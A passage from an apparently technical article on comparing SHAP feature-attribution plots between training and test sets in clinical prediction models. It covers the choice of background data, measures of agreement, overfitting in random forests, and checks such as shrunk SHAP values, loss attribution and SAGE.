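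TreeSHAP's path-dependent mode avoids this problem because its weights always come from the training patients. For marginal values, the researcher has to supply the same background data both times, which can be a table of patients. According to SHAP's documentation, the library's standard wrapper for background data keeps at most 100 patients by default and samples them at random from larger tables. A researcher who wants to use all 1,550 lung cancer patients therefore has to raise the limit. Saving the sampled rows is safer than recording the random seed, because SHAP 0.42 changed the sampling function and the same seed may pick different patients in older and newer versions.

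### The train and test report in Probatus

Probatus, an open-source Python library from the Dutch bank ING, automates the comparison for tree-based and linear models. For each feature, it reports the mean absolute SHAP value and the signed mean SHAP value in the training and test sets. It also prints the AUC for each set under its bar charts and summary plots.

Probatus' *Tree Model Interpretation using SHAP* compares training and test SHAP values for a random forest with four simulated features, 800 training rows and 200 test rows. The most important feature, f1, has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.315 in both sets, and the next, f4, has 0.091 in the training set and 0.087 in the test set. The developers consider the training values biased because the model learned from those rows. They say a significant gap between the training and test values may indicate a shift in the features, a shift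 in the outcome, or overfitting, but they give no threshold. If the test AUC is much lower than the training AUC, they recommend refitting the model with tighter limits on its complexity, because the explanation might be misleading.

This interpretation of a gap is too generous. SHAP values don't use outcomes, so if the outcomes change but the features don't, all four numbers stay the same. Agreement between the numbers probably doesn't rule out overfitting either.

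The developers then subtract 5 from f1 and add 5 to f4 in every test row and run the report again. The test values for both features fall to exactly 0, while the training values stay at 0.317 and 0.087. This gap reveals the shift. But although f1 is now at the extreme end of its range in every test row, a reader could easily conclude that the model ignores it in the test set.

The cause is almost certainly the background. The source code in Probatus' *Model Interpretation using SHAP* computes SHAP values for each set separately and supplies no common background. After the subtraction, every test row falls on the same side of every threshold the trees apply to f1, so swapping one test row's f1 for another's doesn't change the prediction. Against the training background, f1 would probably have had large SHAP values, mostly of one sign. A shift of 5 is hard to miss, but a modest one could pass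 unnoticed, as the ten extra years of age did in the linear model.

The training columns also changed between the two runs, although the model and the training rows were the same. The mean SHAP value of f1 went from 0.009 to −0.056, a change 15 times the 0.004 gap between training and test in the first run. The likely reason is that each run drew a new background sample, and the Probatus developers warn that results are not reproducible without a random seed. The mean absolute value barely changed, from 0.315 to 0.317. The developers consider it crucial to compare the ordinary means between the two sets, but in this example sampling noise affects those means the most.

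### How many background patients are enough

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured how much the choice of background patients affects SHAP values. They used 44,918 admissions, 3,958 of which ended in death, from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital's intensive care units. They trained a small neural network on 70% of the admissions and explained its predictions for the other 30% using Deep SHAP, a fast approximate method for neural networks. For each background size from 100 to 1,000, they drew 100 different backgrounds from the training data and recalculated the SHAP values with each one.

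The SHAP values varied much less between draws as the background grew. The variance of age's SHAP values between draws, summed over the explained patients, fell from 153 with 100 background patients to 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. Across the model's 21 features, increasing the background from 100 to 1,000 patients cut the variance by a factor of 5 to 23, compared with the factor of about 10 that sampling theory predicts.

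To compare rankings, Yuan and colleagues divided each one into quarters and used two scores. The Jaccard index is the number of features that two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. Averaged over the quarters, it rose from 0.868 with 100 background patients to 0.924 with 1,000, so features mostly stayed in the same quarter of the ranking. The other score, adapted from a measure of translation quality, measures how often neighbouring features in one ranking are also neighbours, in the same order, in the other. It rose from 0.432 to only 0.644. Even these values overstate the agreement, because the formula takes a fourth root, and a quarter in which half of the neighbouring pairs match still scores 0.84.

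The middle of the ranking was the least stable. With 1,000 background patients, the order score was 0.657 for the top quarter, 0.476 for the second, 0.624 for the third and 0.818 for the bottom. If the training and test plots used different background samples, that alone may explain why a feature ranks seventh in one and ninth in the other. Yuan and colleagues recommend as large a background as the computer can handle, and suggest timing a run with 100 patients first.

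Their exact numbers come from one dataset and one neural network and may not carry over to boosted trees. In a paired comparison, using the same background sample for both sets removes part of the problem. In a linear model, the difference between the two sets' mean SHAP values is the coefficient β times the difference between their mean feature values. The background mean μ cancels out, so a poor background sample shifts both rows by the same amount. It can still distort the mean absolute values, which depend on where zero is.

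### Whether to balance deaths and survivors

Most clinical outcomes are uncommon, so a random background consists mainly of patients who did not have the outcome. Liu, Ning and colleagues examined the effect of this imbalance in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022). They again used MIMIC-III, with 21 features and a mortality of 8.8%, and their neural network had a test AUC of 0.827. They compared a background with 8.8% deaths to one with 50%. They also compared explanations for two groups of patients, one of 8,982 with the original mortality and one of 1,579 that remained after they removed enough survivors to make the deaths half of the group.

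With the original background data, 14 marked dots in the summary plot went against the general trend for their feature, such as an age dot that broke the pattern of older age raising the predicted risk. Switching to the balanced background data corrected all but three of them. Blood urea nitrogen and age stayed near the top of the ranking in both versions.

Liu, Ning and colleagues report that balancing the explained patients as well corrected two of the remaining three dots. But a patient's SHAP values depend only on the model, the background and that patient, so removing survivors from the plot without changing the background can only delete dots. The last dot belonged to a patient with an extremely high chloride level, and the researchers concluded that this patient was a real outlier.

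New networks trained on only the top-ranked features, from the top 3 up to the top 20, generally had better AUCs when the features came from the balanced ranking rather than the original one. Explaining the smaller group of patients also cut the running time from 17.07 to 3.72 minutes.

Balancing the explained patients by outcome changes how much each group contributes to a feature's rank. At 8.8% mortality, survivors make up 91% of the patients in the mean absolute SHAP value. If a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is 1.0 among patients who died and 0.2 among survivors, its overall mean is 0.27 in the original mix and 0.60 in a balanced one. A feature with a mean of 0.4 in both groups would rank above it in the original mix and below it in the balanced one. Either choice is defensible, but the training and test plots have to use the same one. Balancing both sets to 50% also hides any difference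 in their real mortality, so the original mix is the better default for a comparison, with a balanced version as an extra.

### Measuring the difference

Readers may disagree about whether two plots look alike, so it helps to calculate the difference. The made-up model of age and creatinine shows how much the choice of measure matters. In its training set, the four types of patient are equally common. In its test set, 80% of patients are old instead of 50%, and half of each age group still has high creatinine. With the training set as the background for both, each type of patient keeps the SHAP values in the first table, and only the proportion of each type changes.

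| Measure | Age | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value, training | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value, test | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Ratio, test to training | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Mean SHAP value, training | 0 | 0 |
| Mean SHAP value, test | 0.09 | 0 |
| Distance between distributions | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Rank correlation measures how closely the order of the features matches between the training and test data. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. Here it is 1, the maximum, because every feature has the same rank in both sets, with creatinine first. It ignores the size and direction of the effects, and a change in rank counts the same at the top of the ranking as at the bottom. In a nine-feature model, swapping the first and second features lowers it from 1 to 0.983, and so does swapping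 the eighth and ninth.

A simpler measure is the number of top features that the two sets share, for example how many features are in the top five for both the training and test sets. This overlap is high by chance when there are few features. Two random orderings of nine features share 2.8 of their top five on average. It also ignores order within the top five, and it can drop when two features of nearly equal importance swap places at the cutoff.

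The ratio of mean absolute SHAP values does take size into account. In the table, however, it is 1.00 for age, whose distribution changed a lot, and 1.15 for creatinine, whose distribution did not change. Young and old patients have SHAP values for age of the same average size but opposite sign, so having more old patients does not change the mean absolute value. Creatinine has a larger effect in old patients, so its mean absolute value rises when there are more of them. The ratio is also unstable for features that hardly matter. In the first Probatus run, f2 had the ratio furthest from 1, at 0.91, but its mean absolute values were only 0.006 and 0.007.

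A distance between distributions compares all the SHAP values in a row instead of their average. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance the dots in one set would have to move to match the other, after adjusting for the number of patients. It has the same units as the SHAP values. It detects the change in age, where the distance is 0.09, and the smaller change in creatinine, which the ordinary mean misses. But it ignores colour, so two rows could match perfectly even if high values of the feature raise the risk in one and lower it in the other.

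A simple check for agreement in direction is whether the correlation between a feature's values and its SHAP values has the same sign in the training and test sets. This doesn't work for a feature like potassium if both low and high levels raise the predicted risk, since the correlation is then close to zero and its sign can differ between the sets by chance. For a single fitted model without interactions, the directions agree automatically when both sets use the same background data, because the same feature value always gets the same SHAP value. The check is more informative for models with strong interactions or for comparing refits.

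Any of these measures will differ somewhat between two random groups of patients, and a bootstrap interval estimates by how much. The researcher draws a new group of the same size from each set, with replacement, and recalculates the measure. After repeating this perhaps 1,000 times, the researcher reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This is quick because each patient's SHAP values stay the same. The interval doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of background patients or uncertainty about the model. Measuring the first requires new background samples, and measuring the second requires refitting the model. Comparing a random 274 of the lung cancer training patients with the other 1,276 would also show how large a gap to expect from chance.

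### How three clinical studies made the comparison

Published studies that draw on a single source of patients tend to do much less than this. Zhang et al. (2025), in *Development of machine learning models to predict the risk of fungal infection*, studied patients after flexible ureteroscopy, an operation to break up kidney stones. Their XGBoost model used 13 features and had an AUC of 1.0000 in the training set, 0.9659 in a randomly chosen validation set and 0.9855 in a test set of later patients. They published a bar chart and a summary plot for the 3,463 training patients beside the same charts for the 383 validation patients.

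This is the standard paired layout, but their results section presents the charts without comparing them. The validation charts also include few informative patients. The sensitivities in Zhang et al. imply that only 16 people in the validation set had an infection. About 3% of all patients in the study were bedridden, so the validation row for that feature probably includes around a dozen of them. Neither a visible difference nor a close match in that row would mean much. Zhang et al. had also used the validation set to help choose XGBoost from nine algorithms. They did not use the 308 later patients for that choice, so those patients would have provided a more independent comparison, but the figure leaves them out.

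In *Study on risk factors of diabetic peripheral neuropathy*, Lian, Qi and colleagues (2023) pooled data on 1,278 people with diabetes from two hospitals in China to predict nerve damage. They captioned their SHAP figure *Comparison of XGBoost Model Interpretations using SHAP across Different Dataset Splits*. In their results, they use it to list the ten most influential features and the direction of each feature's effect, but they report no measure of how well the splits agree. They also don't make clear in their methods section whether they refitted the model for each split, so it is unclear whether the figure compares groups of patients or different models.

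A bigger problem is that they balanced the two outcome groups before splitting the data. Their method creates artificial patients by blending similar real ones. It expanded the group without nerve damage from 530 people to 700, so at least 170 were artificial. Some artificial patients in the training set could be blends of real people in the test set, and vice versa. That makes the two sets more alike than two groups of real patients would be, so agreement between their SHAP plots is less informative.

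Peng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A simple machine learning model for the prediction of acute kidney injury*, studied patients aged 65 or older who had had an operation other than heart surgery. The training set was the 6,753 patients treated up to March 2021, and the validation set was the 3,808 treated afterwards. The researchers computed SHAP values for everyone in both sets and pooled them in one summary plot, so the plot cannot show whether the model relies on the same features in both.

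About half of the dots belong to patients whose data trained the model, because Peng and colleagues used 80% of the training set for fitting and the rest for choosing between models. If a feature had behaved differently in the later patients, their dots would only have widened that feature's row, and a reader would probably have taken this for an interaction. The researchers could have drawn separate plots for the two periods from the SHAP values they already had, though these might well have looked alike, since they found that the features had similar distributions in both periods.

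## What agreement between training and test plots shows

Once the model and background data are fixed, a patient's SHAP values depend only on that patient's features, not on the outcome. If a clerical error swapped deaths and survivals throughout the test set, a test AUC of 0.80 would become 0.20, but the SHAP summary plot would not change.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, write this out for a decision tree. The SHAP value of feature i is

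φᵢ = Σ aᵢₗ wₗ

The sum runs over the tree's leaves. The value wₗ is the share of training patients in leaf l who had the outcome. The coefficient aᵢₗ depends on the tree's splits, the explained patient's features, the background data and the method of filling in unknown features. Outcomes can affect SHAP values only through the fitting of the tree, which uses no test patients.

The mean absolute SHAP value is the average of a fixed function of the features. Two large random samples from one population have nearly the same distribution of features, so their averages are nearly the same whether the model has learned physiology or noise.

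### A model that has learned noise

A hypothetical model's risk score is x1 + 0.5·x2, where x1 and x2 are independent standard normal features. The true log-odds of death equal x1, so x2 is unrelated to death. The model gives x2 weight only because x2 happened to be higher among the training patients who died. This can easily happen in a small study. With 60 training patients, roughly one noise feature in twelve would get a coefficient of at least 0.5, positive or negative, by chance.

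The score is linear and both background means are close to 0, so the marginal SHAP values are about x1 and 0.5·x2. The mean absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the mean absolute SHAP values are about 0.80 for x1 and 0.40 for x2 in both the training set and the test set. The two summary plots also match in feature order, width and colour, with high values of x2 on the right in both. A third of the total credit goes to x2, which is noise, and nothing in either plot distinguishes that share from the rest.

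The test AUC is about 0.71 for the score that includes the noise, and it would be about 0.74 for a score that used x1 alone. A researcher who has only the model with the noise doesn't know that 0.74 was possible, so the test AUC is of little help in detecting the problem.

Leakage can produce the same agreement. A leaked billing code for brain death would have a long row of dots in both plots.

### Why SHAP values can be larger for training patients

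Training patients differ from a fresh sample of the same population only in that the model has adapted to them. An overfitted model can make more extreme predictions for them than for similar new patients. A patient's SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the baseline, so more extreme predictions mean larger SHAP values overall.

The effect is easiest to see in a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees. Each tree learns from a random sample of the training patients, drawn with replacement. On average, about 63% of the training patients appear in each tree's sample and are "in-bag" for that tree. The others are "out-of-bag". If the trees keep splitting until every leaf contains only deaths or only survivors, wₗ is always 1 or 0, and each tree correctly predicts the outcome of every in-bag patient.

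Suppose the baseline is 0.30 and a training patient's true risk is also 0.30, which is what the out-of-bag trees predict on average. If the patient died, the forest predicts 0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 0.30 = 0.74, so the patient's SHAP values add up to 0.74 − 0.30 = 0.44. If the patient survived, the forest predicts 0.11 and the SHAP values add up to −0.19. A typical test patient with the same true risk gets a prediction near 0.30, so their SHAP values add up to about zero.

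A test patient with the same features as that training patient would get the same SHAP values, but such matches are rare. Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, describe the forest as learning "local probability peaks". In their simulations, these peaks often produced a nearly perfect training AUC without much effect on the test AUC. They conclude that fully grown trees, though commonly recommended, are a poor choice for estimating probabilities.

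The gap between training and held-out performance can be very large in clinical data. *Identifying Predictors of Inpatient Verbal Aggression in a Forensic Psychiatric Setting* describes a forest of 15,000 trees with an AUC of 0.94 on its training patients. The AUC was 0.60 for out-of-bag predictions, which use only the trees that were not trained on the patient being predicted. The researchers attributed the difference to overfitting and based the rest of their analysis on the out-of-bag predictions.

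SHAP values can be larger in the training set than in the test set without changing how the features rank. If three features have mean absolute SHAP values of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.03 in the training set and 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02 in the test set, the rank correlation is 1 and each feature's share of the total is the same in both sets. Comparing ranks would not reveal the overfitting, but the ratio of test to training values would be 0.67 for every feature. Comparing how far the predictions lie from the baseline in each set is a direct way to check whether SHAP values are smaller overall in the test set.

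The amount of shrinkage depends on the model. In the brain bleed study by Hu and colleagues, LightGBM had a much higher AUC on the training set than on the test set, so its training SHAP values were probably larger. Their logistic regression had about the same AUC on both, so there is little reason to expect its training values to be larger.

### Noise features in random forests

Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, tested how much credit SHAP values give to features that a forest has picked up by chance. The simulation had 120 rows, a yes-or-no outcome and five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In one version, no feature was related to the outcome, yet the continuous feature and those with many categories received much more credit than the others.

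A tree can split these features in more places. A feature with two categories allows only one split, but a continuous feature measured in 120 patients allows up to 119. With more possible splits, it is more likely that one of them separates the outcomes by chance.

In another version, the outcome depended only on the two-category feature, with a probability of 0.35 in one category and 0.65 in the other. SHAP values were still biased towards the continuous and many-category features, and they separated the two-category feature from the noise only moderately well.

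Loecher considers this a violation of SHAP's "missingness" property, under which a missing feature gets no credit, but the forest had split on the noise features, so they did change its predictions. A SHAP value of zero would have described the forest wrongly. Accurate SHAP values reproduce the forest's mistake of using noise to make predictions.

Loecher's best-known example is a forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and passenger number. Passenger number received credit even though it is just an identifier. Loecher randomly shuffled the numbers to remove any real information they might have contained, such as the order of booking, and passenger number still got a sizeable score under Saabas's older attribution method.

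Loecher computed SHAP values separately for the passengers each tree was trained on (in-bag) and those it had not seen (out-of-bag), which is much like comparing training and test patients tree by tree. Passenger number still received credit out of bag, although that credit should have disappeared if it came only from memorised passengers. Loecher concluded that separating the two groups was "not a remedy". The chart scales each set of values to its own maximum, so it shows the features' relative credit but not whether the in-bag values were larger overall.

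This repeats the x2 example with real passengers. A tree that splits at passenger number 400 applies that split to everyone, including people who were not in the training data. Permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy falls when one feature is shuffled, did not assign importance to passenger number because it compares predictions with outcomes.

Held-out SHAP values did help separate real features from noise in a larger simulation. Loecher generated 1,000 rows with 50 features, five of which affected the outcome, and fitted 100 deep trees. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the probability that a real feature ranked above a noise feature was 0.56 for in-bag SHAP values and 0.73 for out-of-bag values, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A noise feature therefore still ranked higher in about a quarter of the out-of-bag comparisons.

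Zhu and colleagues repeated this simulation with 2,000 rows. Ordinary SHAP values scored 0.82 and out-of-bag values 0.85, so the advantage of held-out data was much smaller. The larger sample probably explains part of the improvement, and tree depth may explain some of the remainder. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) reports that SHAP's bias in selecting features increases with tree depth. Splits near the top of a tree are based on many patients, while those near the bottom may be based on two or three.

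Other simulations are more favourable to SHAP when the real signal is strong enough. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023) tests several importance measures, including TreeSHAP, on forests with noise features. In one test, the outcome depended only on the feature with the fewest distinct values, much as in Loecher's second simulation. TreeSHAP and all the other measures except MDI identified this feature. MDI, the default in most random forest software, adds up how much each feature's splits improve the fit to the training outcomes. In another test, with correlated features, TreeSHAP ranked the real features slightly above the noise when the signal explained 40% of the variation in the outcome. When the signal explained 10%, TreeSHAP no longer ranked them above the noise, though three other measures did.

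A clinical model with a few strong predictors may therefore have three sensible features at the top of the plot even if the lower half is noise. Surprising new "risk factors" also tend to appear in the lower half.

### Other reasons for a gap

Memorisation is only one explanation for a difference between the training and test plots. The score x1 + 0.5·x2 shows how large the others can be:

| Test set | Mean absolute SHAP value, x1 | Mean absolute SHAP value, x2 |
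|---|---|---|
| Very large sample from the same population | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 274 patients from the same population (95% range) | 0.73 to 0.87 | 0.36 to 0.43 |
| x1 higher by 1 in every patient | 1.17 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation of x2 doubled | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| SHAP values on the probability scale instead of log-odds | Below 0.20 | Below 0.10 |

The second row shows sampling noise for a test set the size of the one in the lung cancer study by Prelaj and colleagues. The next two rows show covariate shift. When x1 is higher in every patient, its mean absolute SHAP value rises by almost half, although x1 predicts death just as well as before. When x2, the noise feature, varies more, it looks as important as x1. From a gap of this kind, the researcher can tell that the patients are different, but not whether the model is wrong about them.

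Researchers should first rule out a mismatch in the settings (the last row), because checking takes only minutes. Differences in the background sample, the TreeSHAP mode or the limit on the number of features can also create a gap. A bootstrap interval then shows whether sampling noise is a plausible explanation, and a table of feature distributions shows whether the patients differ. The table should include correlations between the main features, because combinations of features can differ between the two sets even when each feature has the same distribution in both. If none of these explains the gap and the model stayed the same, memorisation is the most likely cause.

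A close match makes all of these problems less likely. It would reassure a researcher who feared that the test patients were unusual or that the model had memorised its training set on a large scale, but it would not reassure them about x2.

### The COMPAS comparison

One published comparison seems to show that SHAP values often disagree between training and test data. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, searched for groups of people in whom a feature has an unusually large or small effect on a model's predictions. One of their datasets was COMPAS, which has records of 6,172 criminal defendants and is often used to predict reoffending within two years. As a side check, they plotted each feature's importance in the training data against its importance in the test data, so a perfectly consistent method would put every feature on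 the diagonal.

Two other attribution methods came very close to this. LIME fits a simple model around each prediction, and the other method uses gradients, which measure how fast the prediction changes as a feature changes. Chang and colleagues call SHAP "inconsistent" by comparison.

This contradicts the argument above only if they kept the model fixed. They use the same symbol, h, for the model in both sets, which suggests that they did, but they do not say so outright or specify the background data. Refitting the model or changing the background data could by itself move the points off the diagonal.

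Another possible explanation is that they measure a feature's importance by averaging its signed SHAP values, so positive and negative values cancel. When the training set is also the background dataset, every feature's mean signed SHAP value over the training set is zero. In a test set from the same population, the mean differs from zero only because of sampling noise.

For the model x1 + 0.5·x2, a scatter plot of signed means would show two points close to zero, not necessarily on the diagonal. With mean absolute values, the points would lie on the diagonal at 0.80 and 0.40. Average gradients would also lie on the diagonal, because the gradient is 1 for x1 and 0.5 for x2 in every patient.

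Other results in the same study fit this explanation. The mean SHAP value of age in the COMPAS data was 0.012 overall, but 0.41 in a subgroup that made up 4% of the data. A signed average over everyone can be a poor measure of how much a feature matters for some of them. Chang and colleagues also found that the differences between subgroups and the whole dataset were much the same in training and test data. In a linear model, the background mean cancels out of such a difference, so a poor choice of background would not affect it.

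The scatter is therefore weak evidence that the model relied on different features in the two sets. Repeating the comparison with mean absolute SHAP values, one saved model and one background sample would be a much better test.

### Which patients to explain

Many papers have room for only one SHAP plot, and researchers disagree about whether it should show training patients or held-out ones.

In *OTCliM*, Pierzyna, Basu and Saathof (2025) used weather records to predict how strongly turbulence near the ground distorts light. They computed SHAP values on each model's training data, a year of measurements. They argue that accurate estimates of importance need predictions close to the truth, because SHAP values explain a model's prediction rather than the true value. Predictions are usually closest in the training data, and using those data lets them study what the model has learned without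 the added effect of its errors on new data. They also make the practical point that a final model often uses all the available data, which leaves no held-out rows to explain.

The first argument is reasonable for their models, which also predicted four held-out years accurately. It fails for an overfitted forest, whose training predictions are close to the truth because the trees have stored the outcomes. Good agreement with the training outcomes is then a reason to distrust the SHAP values.

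Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), by contrast, set aside a group of rows just for SHAP values, because they expect training rows to inflate the credit of features that the model has memorised. Their paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, is mainly about how boosting can favour whichever of several correlated features it happens to use first. In their simulated data, they set aside 8% of the 5,000 rows, or 400. The same share of a 300-patient clinical study would be 24 people. In the made-up score, the mean absolute SHAP value of x1 over 24 people could easily be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.04.

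Cross-validation avoids this loss. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, used it to explain a LightGBM model that predicts whether an AI agent will complete a software task. They used five folds, so each of the 9,191 attempts was explained by a model not trained on it. The hip fracture study by Chen, Huang and colleagues used held-out patients in a similar way. However, the final plot combines several models, each with its own splits and baseline, so some of the spread in a row may come from differences between the models.

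For SHAP plots in a clinical paper, held-out patients are the better default because doctors will use the model on new patients. If the model has memorised its training patients, a plot of their SHAP values can exaggerate how much the features will change predictions for new ones. A training plot is still useful alongside the held-out plot, since a difference in the size of the SHAP values can reveal memorisation. When the final model was trained on every patient, SHAP values from cross-validation are a good substitute, provided the paper states that they come from several models.

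Whether researchers explain training or test patients matters less than either side suggests when the question is whether a feature is real. Using held-out patients removes the inflation in SHAP values that comes from memorised outcomes, but the model keeps the splits it learned from noise. The made-up feature x2 has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.40 in both plots. To detect that it is not real, researchers need the outcomes of new patients or a second model fitted to different patients.

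## Checks that detect reliance on noise

### Explaining the same patients with two models

A chance pattern in one group of patients is unlikely to recur in another. If a researcher fits two models to different patients, both should use a real feature in much the same way, but they will probably disagree about a noise feature. Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, built a check on this idea:

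1. Split the patients at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Fit one model to A and another to B, with the same settings.
3. Compute SHAP values for the patients in B with both models. Model B gives the "in" values, because it learned from these patients. Model A gives the "out" values.
4. For each feature, fit a straight line that predicts the out values from the in values. Record its slope and its R², the share of the variation in the out values that the line accounts for.
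5. Multiply the in values by the slope. The resulting "shrunk" SHAP values should be close to zero for noise features.

Loecher tried this on 240 simulated rows with five features, only one of which affected the outcome. R² was 0.91 for that feature and at most 0.05 for the other four. Shrinking hardly changed the informative feature's SHAP values but moved the others towards zero.

He also reused his earlier simulation with 50 features. Feature 1 takes 2 distinct values, feature 2 takes 3, and so on up to 51. The five real features always come from the first ten, so most noise features offer a tree more places to split than any real feature does. Leaves can be as small as one row. The score is again the probability that a real feature ranks above a noise feature:

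| Importance measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP values | 0.66 |
| Out-of-bag SHAP values | 0.73 |
| Shrunk SHAP values | 0.89 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 |
| MDI | 0.10 |

MDI ranks the features almost backwards, and shrinking helps much more than switching to out-of-bag patients. Loecher gives the sample size as 2,000 rows, but the other four scores are identical to those in his 2020 paper, which used 1,000, so the real size is uncertain.

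The procedure needs two fits, each on only half the patients. In a random forest, a researcher can avoid the second fit by computing SHAP values tree by tree and comparing each patient's in-bag and out-of-bag averages. This had a similar effect in Loecher's simulations. Shrunk values no longer add up to the prediction minus the baseline. Loecher restores the sum by multiplying all of a patient's shrunk values by one constant, though this constant can be very large when the shrunk values sum to nearly zero.

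R² cannot separate noise from real features in a linear model, although Loecher describes the method as model-agnostic. If model B gives a noise feature a weight of 0.5 and model A gives it −0.1, both sets of SHAP values are linear functions of that feature, so R² is 1, just as it is for a real feature. Only the slope, −0.2 here, shows that the models differ. The same thing happens with a two-category feature such as sex in any model with few interactions, because a straight line always fits two points. In Loecher's five-feature simulation, the real feature had two categories and none of the noise features did, which may account for part of the gap between 0.91 and 0.05.

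A real feature can also fail the check. If creatinine and urea carry much the same information, model A may rely on one and model B on the other.

Loecher cautions that the importance SHAP values assign to noise features is a "bias" only if the aim is to learn which features matter in patients, because the values correctly describe the forest itself. Shrunk values therefore no longer describe the fitted model, so a paper should report them alongside the ordinary values, not instead of them. He calls the underlying problem "interpretational overfitting", meaning that including noise features often reduces accuracy only slightly but can make the explanation very misleading.

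### Weighting SHAP values by the outcome

A researcher who has the outcomes of held-out patients can check a feature without fitting a second model. In the 2020 paper, Loecher multiplied each SHAP value by the patient's outcome (1 or 0) before averaging, so only patients whose outcome was 1 contributed. A real feature raises these patients' predictions on average, while the positive and negative SHAP values of a noise feature should cancel out.

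The idea comes from *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, which shows that MDI is also an average of this kind. For each tree, MDI equals the covariance between a feature's contribution to the predictions and the outcomes, computed over the patients used to train that tree. The tree's splits were fitted to those same outcomes, so even a noise feature gets a positive covariance. Using out-of-bag patients removes this bias because their outcomes did not influence the splits.

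The score x1 + 0.5·x2, in which x2 is noise, shows the difference. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the outcome is now a continuous measure of severity equal to x1 plus random variation, and the researcher fits the model by least squares. The model gives x2 a weight of 0.5 because x2 and severity happen to have a covariance of 0.5 in the training set. The SHAP value of x2 is 0.5·x2, so its outcome-weighted average is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the training set and 0 in the test set. For x1, the average is 1 in both sets.

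In Loecher's Titanic forest, weighting removed passenger number's out-of-bag credit. It also separated real from noise features more clearly in the five-feature simulation. Loecher showed these results only in charts and did not score the method on the 50-feature simulation, so there is less evidence for weighting than for shrinking. But weighting takes almost no extra computation once the SHAP values exist. It also works for a feature like potassium, where both low and high levels raise the risk, because it compares the outcome with the SHAP value rather than the potassium level.

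A shift in a feature's values can make the outcome-weighted average of its SHAP values misleading. If x2 is higher by 1 in every test patient, its average SHAP value is 0.5. With a yes-or-no outcome and a death rate of 30%, the weighted average would be 0.15 even though x2 is still noise. Subtracting the feature's mean SHAP value before multiplying by the outcome fixes this.

The check also gives a feature a higher score when the model overweights it. If the model gave x1 a weight of 2 instead of 1, the outcome-weighted average would double, but x1 would no longer reduce the squared error in the test set.

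### Attributing the loss instead of the prediction

A loss measures how wrong one prediction is. For classifiers it is usually the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A predicted death risk of 0.80 has a log loss of 0.22 if the patient dies and 1.61 if the patient survives. The Shapley formula can divide this loss among the features just as it divides the prediction. A feature with a negative value made the prediction more accurate, and one with a positive value made it less accurate.

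For the severity example, squared error is the natural loss, and treating x2 as unknown means replacing it with its mean of 0. In the training set, using x2 lowers the average loss by 0.25. In the test set, the model still adds 0.5·x2 to every prediction, but x2 doesn't help predict severity there, so using it raises the average loss by the average of (0.5·x2)², which is 0.25. The ordinary SHAP values of x2 look the same in both sets.

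In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg and colleagues extended TreeSHAP's interventional mode to explain a model's loss. The algorithm rescales the credits from each background patient, as it does for probabilities, but here they add up to the loss of the explained patient's prediction minus the loss of the background patient's prediction, with both losses calculated using the explained patient's outcome. They used 200 background patients.

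This method averages losses over the background, whereas the 0.25 figures come from averaging the predictions before computing the loss. For x2 it gives −0.50 in the training set and 0 in the test set. The gap between the sets is the same under both methods, but a researcher who expects noise to have a clearly positive value in the test set could miss it.

Lundberg and colleagues tested loss attribution on a model that predicts how long a surgical procedure will take. The model is not a classifier, but the method works the same way. Their data covered 147,000 procedures from two large hospitals, with 2,185 features. They trained the model on the first year of data, then ran it on the next three years to simulate hospital use.

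As a test, they relabelled operating room 6 as room 13, and room 13 as room 6, in the last third of the data. The swap was not visible in the overall error because those rooms handle a small fraction of the procedures, but the loss attributed to the room 6 feature clearly changed from negative to positive.

The same plots also revealed two unplanned problems. Soon after the simulated deployment began, the loss attributed to general anaesthesia spiked because a broken link in one hospital's record system had left the anaesthesia field blank for some procedures. The other problem developed slowly. The feature for ablation, a catheter treatment for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), lowered the loss at first but raised it by the end, because new catheters and staffing changes had made these procedures shorter. The difference between the first 30,000 and the last 60,000 test procedures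 was very unlikely to be due to chance (P = 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹). Ordinary SHAP values would probably have missed this, since the fixed model kept adjusting its predictions for an ablation in the same way.

Loss attribution detected these problems because it measures whether using a feature brings predictions closer to the outcomes. None of them was overfitting, but a feature the model learned from noise also fails that test.

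### SAGE

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE), which estimates each feature's average effect on the loss directly. It works with any model:

1. Pick a patient at random and put the features in a random order.
2. Compute the loss of the average prediction for this patient's outcome.
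3. Reveal the patient's features one at a time. After each one, fill in the remaining features from background patients, average the model's predictions and compute the loss again.
4. Credit each fall in the loss to the feature just revealed.
5. Repeat with many patients and orders, and average the credits.

A positive SAGE value means that the feature helps, which is the opposite of the sign convention in loss attribution. The values for x2 are therefore 0.25 in the training set and −0.25 in the test set. The SAGE values add up to the total improvement over predicting the average for everyone.

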